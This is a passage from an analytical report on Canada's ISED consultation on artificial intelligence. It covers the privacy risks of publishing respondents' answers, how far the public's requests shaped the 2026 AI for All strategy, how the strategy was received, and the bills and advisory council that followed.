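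Demographic details make respondents easier to identify. ISED's percentages imply that about five respondents gave Yukon as their location and only two gave the Northwest Territories. The Summary lists seven age groups, 13 locations (counting "outside Canada") and 17 sectors, which makes 1,547 possible combinations. Only 1,860 people named a sector, so each combination would have at most 1.2 people on average. If the file gives all three details for each respondent, Ontario's technology workers would be hard to single out, but many other people would be the only one with their combination.

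A respondent can be the only one of their kind in the file without being identified. Someone looking for the nurse would need to know or guess that the nurse had taken part, and only about one Canadian in 3,700 did. The anecdotes are probably the bigger danger, because a reader who recognizes a story can identify the respondent without the demographic data.

ISED's framework requires staff to remove identifying details and combine individual records before using personal information for research or statistics. For small groups, staff must either withhold anything that would allow re-identification or merge the results with those of a larger group. ISED removed names but published individual answers. The rule might not apply if ISED considers publication part of the consultation's original purpose. If ISED stated what it removed and how it searched for that information, readers could judge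 how seriously it took the risk of re-identification.

### What ISED disclosed, and what others did

ISED was more open than many ministries would have been. It named its models, acknowledged using them to write some of the text, and released the public's answers and the Task Force reports along with its Summary.

ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), a discussion paper for its next consultation, describes transparency as information about when AI systems are in use, how they work, and their capabilities and limitations. On these points, ISED's Summary clearly states that AI was used and roughly outlines how the pipeline worked, but it includes almost nothing about the pipeline's limitations.

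The Treasury Board's 2024 consultation on the use of AI in the public service gave ISED a federal precedent. It drew on more than 300 submissions and consultations. The Government of Canada report on it discloses that staff used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to help summarize the online submissions and to draft and edit parts of the text. Staff removed personal identifiers, including the names of people and companies, before using Copilot. The strategy team reviewed and fact-checked the content.

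That three-sentence disclosure makes clear whether staff removed names before or after the models processed the answers, which ISED's full page does not. The Treasury Board disclosed less in other ways, omitting Copilot's version, where the data went and any success rate. Removing names would also have left most anecdotes intact. It was far easier to do with a few hundred submissions than with 64,600 answers, for which ISED would have needed software to find names and people to check the doubtful cases.

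Britain's Incubator for AI went further in disclosing its method by publishing the code and prompts for ThemeFinder, the software Consult uses to sort responses. Outsiders can read the prompts without seeing anyone's answers. They cannot tell from the code where a department ran the software or what data it removed first, so ISED would still have to answer Attard-Frost's privacy questions separately even if it published its code.

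### Open data and privacy

Scassa argues that releasing the data immediately should be standard practice because access to information requests can take months, and by then a ministry may have finished the policy that the data was meant to inform.

Her main example, Geist's critique, relied only on the signed Task Force reports, and publishing those did not reduce anyone's privacy. BetaKit's recount better shows what the public's answers can add, and it needed only the text, not respondents' ages or jobs. Other checks need those details, such as whether older people worried about different things from younger people, or whether one industry supplied most of the support for a tax credit.

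ISED could have released two versions of the responses. The public version would contain the answers, with identifying details removed and the demographic data left out or grouped broadly. Researchers could apply for a fuller version. Canada's Privacy Act already lets a ministry share identifiable information for research if the work cannot reasonably be done without it and the researcher promises in writing not to disclose anything that could identify people.

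The main practical objection to releasing the data immediately is that screening takes time. At ten seconds an answer, checking all 64,600 would take about 180 hours, or about a week for five people. ISED had three months between the close of the consultation and publication, so it could have done this without delaying the release. Checking before release matters because ISED cannot recall downloaded copies.

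ISED used an anonymous online survey for its July 2026 consultation, according to the law firm Miller Thomson (2026). An anonymous form leaves a ministry with fewer names to remove, but respondents can still identify themselves in what they write.

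## From the consultation to the June 2026 strategy

In his foreword to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the full text of AI for All, Solomon calls the plan "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". He cites the 11,000 submissions, the Task Force, and talks with Indigenous leaders and with arts, labour and environmental groups. The rest of the 50-page document doesn't mention the consultation, and the government never links a particular measure to anything respondents wrote. It cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne as evidence that Canadians distrust AI, which is a better source for that than a consultation.

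In February, ISED described what people asked for as "cautious" in the body of its Summary and "balanced" in the conclusion. The government later called it "prudent". The strategy's main target is to increase the share of businesses using AI fivefold.

### What AI for All contains

The government's argument is that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. It sets three aims (trust, opportunity and sovereignty) and divides its measures among six pillars. The main targets are:

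- business adoption of AI up from 12% to 60% by 2034;
- up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031;
- up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people by 2031;
- a 3% increase in GDP, worth nearly C$200 billion, from higher productivity;
- a "world-leading" public supercomputer by 2031.

Some of these targets are less firm than they look. The government promises "up to" 250,000 jobs on page 11 but projects "over" 250,000 on page 21. Half of the 90,000 opportunities for young people would come from the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs.

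The 12% starting point was already out of date. In a July paper, ISED cites Statistics Canada's finding that 19.2% of companies had used AI in the year to the second quarter of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier. The rise came before the strategy's programs could have had any effect. If adoption kept rising by seven points a year, it would reach 60% in 2032, two years early, so meeting the target would not prove that the strategy had worked.

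A government spokesperson put new and expanded funding at C$2.3 billion, according to a news report carried by the privacy group FIPA. Three programs appear to account for nearly three-quarters of it: C$700 million to give smaller firms affordable computing power, C$500 million to invest in growing AI companies, and C$500 million to speed up adoption and commercialization in the regions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million, or about 2%.

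### What became of six requests

The table traces six requests from ISED's Summary into the strategy as the government launched it in June.

| Request | Result | Pages of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-controlled computing | Adopted, alongside foreign providers | 33–34, 41 |
| AI literacy | Adopted | 19 |
| Government as an early customer | Adopted, with no amount | 40 |
| Binding regulation and liability | Privacy and online safety laws postponed; strict liability left out | 15–16 |
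| Consent and payment for creators | Left out | 24 |
| Less energy and water use by data centres | Adopted in part, with no limits | 32 |

**Computing.** Respondents wanted Canadian-controlled facilities to reduce reliance on foreign providers. The government promises the supercomputer and large data centres, and says the infrastructure must be "operated under Canadian control and Canadian law". But it estimates that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and expects large cloud companies to supply much of it. The partnerships it was finalizing would provide 0.85 gigawatts by then, or about 15% of that need.

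Canadian control may also be hard to guarantee. Geist (2026) argues in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that sovereign infrastructure is "sovereignty theatre" without a privacy law strong enough to block foreign demands for data, such as those under the US CLOUD Act.

**Literacy.** Respondents asked for a national literacy strategy, and the government created a National AI Literacy Initiative. Solomon launched it in September with C$13 million (Friesen, 2026, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*). Its free courses are meant for up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers, which works out to about C$12 a person. In the June strategy, the government had promised to train just over 3,000 educators, though a free course may involve less than the training described there.

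Respondents had also worried that people would come to depend on AI to think for them. The government says it does not want Canadians to be "passive users", but it also promises every post-secondary student access to an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks for its user.

**Purchasing.** The government commits to becoming a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI firms. Both the public and the Task Force had asked for this, and ISED's summary of the Task Force reports used the same phrase, "anchor customer". The government gives no figure for how much it will buy. Sennik had urged it to choose between purchasing and subsidies, but it also expands several funding programs.

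**Regulation.** The government promises laws on consumer privacy and online safety but included no draft of either in the June strategy. It also plans a certification program for trustworthy AI products, which Geist describes as voluntary. It does not propose a general AI law, penalties aimed at generative AI or strict liability. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2026) told clients to expect rules for particular risks instead of one overarching law.

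ISED had reported demands for opt-in consent and fair compensation when creators' work is used to train AI. The strategy includes neither, but it sets up a C$50 million Creative Technology Program to support creators "in using AI on their own terms". Geist considers this one of the strategy's better choices because it avoids new licensing mandates, but he criticizes the government for not requiring companies to disclose which works they used for training.

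**Data centres.** Respondents wanted data centres to use less energy and water. The government promises to link new ones with clean energy and "robust environmental standards", and to minimize their carbon footprint and water use. These promises appear in a feature on sustainable data centres, which lacks the list of "key actions" found elsewhere in the strategy. The key action on building centres of at least 100 megawatts, on the next page, includes no environmental conditions.

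The government most fully adopted the three requests that required it to spend money or buy things. It offered a postponement, a substitute or a general promise on the other three, which would have required companies to change what they do.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The government might have funded computing and literacy even without the consultation. Solomon had named sovereignty, trust, adoption and a larger AI industry as his priorities in June 2025, four months before it began. Unpublished's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, a profile researched that fall, reports that he already called "AI for all" the guiding principle of his ministry. The phrase later became the strategy's title.

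ISED's questions also made some of the matches more likely. ISED asked how to improve AI literacy and how much sovereign computing Canada would need, so it was almost certain to receive answers on both subjects. It did not ask about creators' rights or the natural environment.

How much a match tells us depends on how likely the policy was anyway. Suppose the government had a 90% chance of funding sovereign computing if it ignored the answers, and a 95% chance if it took them seriously. Finding that funding in the strategy multiplies the odds that it listened by:

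0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06

That is almost no evidence. For firm limits on data centres, the chances might have been 5% if the government ignored the answers and 30% if it listened. Adopting limits would have multiplied the odds that it listened by six. Their absence multiplies those odds by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which is weak evidence against influence. These chances are invented, but they show why surprising policies are better evidence than expected ones.

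The most plausible example of the consultation's influence is a small one, the government's promise to work with public libraries, "long trusted as hubs for learning", as partners in teaching AI literacy. In its guide, the library federation had encouraged libraries to describe themselves as "trusted institutions", and ISED had reported support for using libraries. The federation's campaign may well have helped, but a government planning free courses for the whole country could easily have thought of libraries on its own.

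Some ideas probably came directly from the Task Force. Open-source software does not appear in ISED's Summary, but the strategy has a page on it. Agrawal had proposed "moonshots" with public goals such as shorter waits for treatment, and the strategy's C$200 million health mission resembles his idea. Solomon said he had read the members' reports himself, so an expert's idea could reach him even if it was missing from ISED's Summary. Ideas from the public that the Summary left out could reach him only if officials went back to the original answers.

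The Logic reports that cabinet invited Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer and a Task Force member, to join its discussion of the strategy at a retreat in Quebec City.

### Did the government move towards safety?

Scassa had called the consultation a rush to a "largely predetermined conclusion". If she was right, the strategy should closely resemble the plans Solomon described in 2025, and on spending it mostly does. Its treatment of safety is the best evidence against her. Solomon began his term by complaining about too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, but the strategy's first pillar is about protecting Canadians.

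A week before the launch, Karadeglija (2026) wrote in *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* that the government had at first signalled a focus on adoption, and that public debate had since shifted towards safety and social effects. The shift she describes is in the debate, not necessarily in the policy. Another possible influence she mentions is that Canada had grown closer to other middle powers that favour regulation more than the United States does.

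Events in 2026 probably explain much of the new emphasis. Sexualized deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok spread on the social platform X, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting on 10 February drew attention to OpenAI's handling of the shooter's account. Scassa told CFJC Today that the changing public profile of AI was perhaps the most significant factor, citing the distrust shown in opinion research and concern about Tumbler Ridge. She said these issues might demand more attention than the government had been prepared to give them.

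Solomon said Tumbler Ridge had not changed the government's approach to the strategy or to regulation, but that "the urgency has changed", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

The strategy's focus on children also fits these events better than it fits the consultation. The strategy's first listed outcome is to protect Canadians, "particularly children", from AI risks and online harms. ISED had not mentioned children in its account of the public's answers.

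Solomon was still holding meetings in May, and these may have added some details to the strategy. It includes six "Workforce Alliances" of employers, unions, governments and others to deal with skills gaps, and BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026) connects these alliances to his promise to listen to labour leaders. But the government had already published the six pillars in April, so the May meetings came too late to change the overall structure.

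On this evidence, the October answers probably supported plans the government already had and added a few details. The government's greater attention to safety probably owes more to later events. Comparing drafts from before and after the analysis would be a better test. ISED could also publish a table of the main requests, with its decision on each and the reason. Creators, for example, could then see whether the government rejected opt-in consent or never considered it.

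### Reception in June 2026

The most common complaint was that the strategy lacked detail. CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026) called it "light on timelines and details", and Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* quoted Conservatives and independent experts who found it "very short on details". BetaKit reported that a senior official told reporters before the release that the government expected to achieve most outcomes by 2031, with the exception of business adoption. The official also said the government would release more information on the new investment fund in the coming months.

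The strategy's plans for legislation drew the sharpest criticism. In BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*, Helen Hayes, a doctoral candidate at McGill University, said the strategy offered young people "remarkably little" beyond literacy programs and a promised online harms law. She wanted risk assessments focused on children, independent safety audits and standards for AI companions. Vass Bednar, who runs the think tank Canadian Shield Institute, wished the government had released a draft privacy bill on the same day as the strategy. Attard-Frost thought the government knew it had to regulate but was "nervous about scaring investment away", which left both citizens and businesses uncertain.

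Carney replied at the launch that legislation on protecting children and on the use of AI would follow within weeks. Owen, who had asked for a new regulator in his Task Force report, was not satisfied with separate protections. He wrote that including them in the strategy would have shown Canadians that their safety and rights were "a core part" of the country's AI ambitions (Rieger, 2026, *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?*).

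Geist was more selective. He thought the government was justified in dropping an AI law modelled on that of the European Union, which has had trouble putting its law into practice. But he thought privacy and online safety laws would not deal with automated hiring or police use of AI, and he could not see why the government had put off clear transparency requirements.

The dispute over workers was partly about whether the job targets were credible. A Conservative critic told Global News that her party did not believe the promise of 90,000 jobs, given that Canada had lost more than 112,000 since January. The NDP leader, Avi Lewis, wanted strong rules to protect workers, youth, privacy, water and energy before the government rushed ahead. NUPGE, a federation of public-sector unions, said in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) that the strategy lacked the legislation needed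 to protect people and the environment.

The strategy partly addresses job losses from AI. Besides the Workforce Alliances, the government promises to track AI's effects on the labour market, assess training for mid-career workers and favour technology that supports workers instead of replacing them. These measures would not stop an employer from replacing staff with AI.

Business groups responded more warmly. Bergen, who had left the Council of Canadian Innovators to head the Canadian Venture Capital & Private Equity Association, welcomed the strategy's ambition.

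### New bills and another consultation

Carney's promise of legislation held up. By late July, as ISED describes, the government had introduced both of the main bills:

- **Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act,** would require social media companies to label realistic synthetic images and recordings. It would also set rules to reduce the risk of chatbots posing as humans or licensed professionals, encouraging emotional dependency, or promoting self-harm or violence.
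- **Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act,** would strengthen control over personal information and require more openness about automated systems that use it to make significant decisions.

Parliament had also recently passed Bill C-16, which covers sexualized deepfakes, and Bill C-25, which covers AI-enabled election misinformation. The request for binding rules, which had been postponed, was now partly met, at least in bills before Parliament. ISED's July paper describes a European directive that makes companies liable for defective AI software, but does not propose a Canadian equivalent.

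The paper accompanied a public consultation on AI transparency, which ran from 23 July to 23 September, twice as long as the October sprint. The consultation covered five areas: identifying AI-generated content, knowing when one is dealing with an AI system, information about how systems work, serious incidents, and AI agents. People could fill in an anonymous survey or email comments.

ISED designed this consultation better than the last one. It supplied background reading and real cases, such as one in which a car dealership's chatbot made a Toronto man an offer that a salesperson then withdrew. The paper has 24 sets of questions. In each of the five areas, ISED asks whether existing practices and laws are good enough, and at the end it asks where action would be premature. People who oppose new rules can say so without rejecting the premise, an option that opponents of AI adoption did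 not have in October.

ISED also asks what companies should disclose about their training data, which gives creators a second chance to argue for disclosure at a minimum. It says the strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes".

ISED notified participants that it might use AI on their feedback and might post their submissions online, and it told them to leave out personal information. It promised a "What We Heard" report but gave no date.

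In the July paper, ISED also cites the October answers, together with polls, as evidence that Canadians worry about privacy, job losses, false information and AI's environmental footprint. Only the polls can support that claim about Canadians in general.

### The National Council

On 2 October Carney created the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, an apparently permanent successor to the Task Force. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the council will advise on how AI for All should evolve, including how to speed up adoption, support national champions and build sovereign infrastructure. It will also advise on making AI safer and protecting democracy. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, will assist the council, but ministers will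 remain responsible for decisions.

Two of the council's 13 members, Agrawal and Pichette, sat on the Task Force, both in its group on scaling champions. Pichette, whose firm is a major investor in Cohere, can now advise on which champions to foster. Bengio also has a seat, which gives AI safety a more prominent advocate than it had on the Task Force. The Task Force included a researcher from the union CUPE, but no council member appears to come from a union or a civil liberties group.
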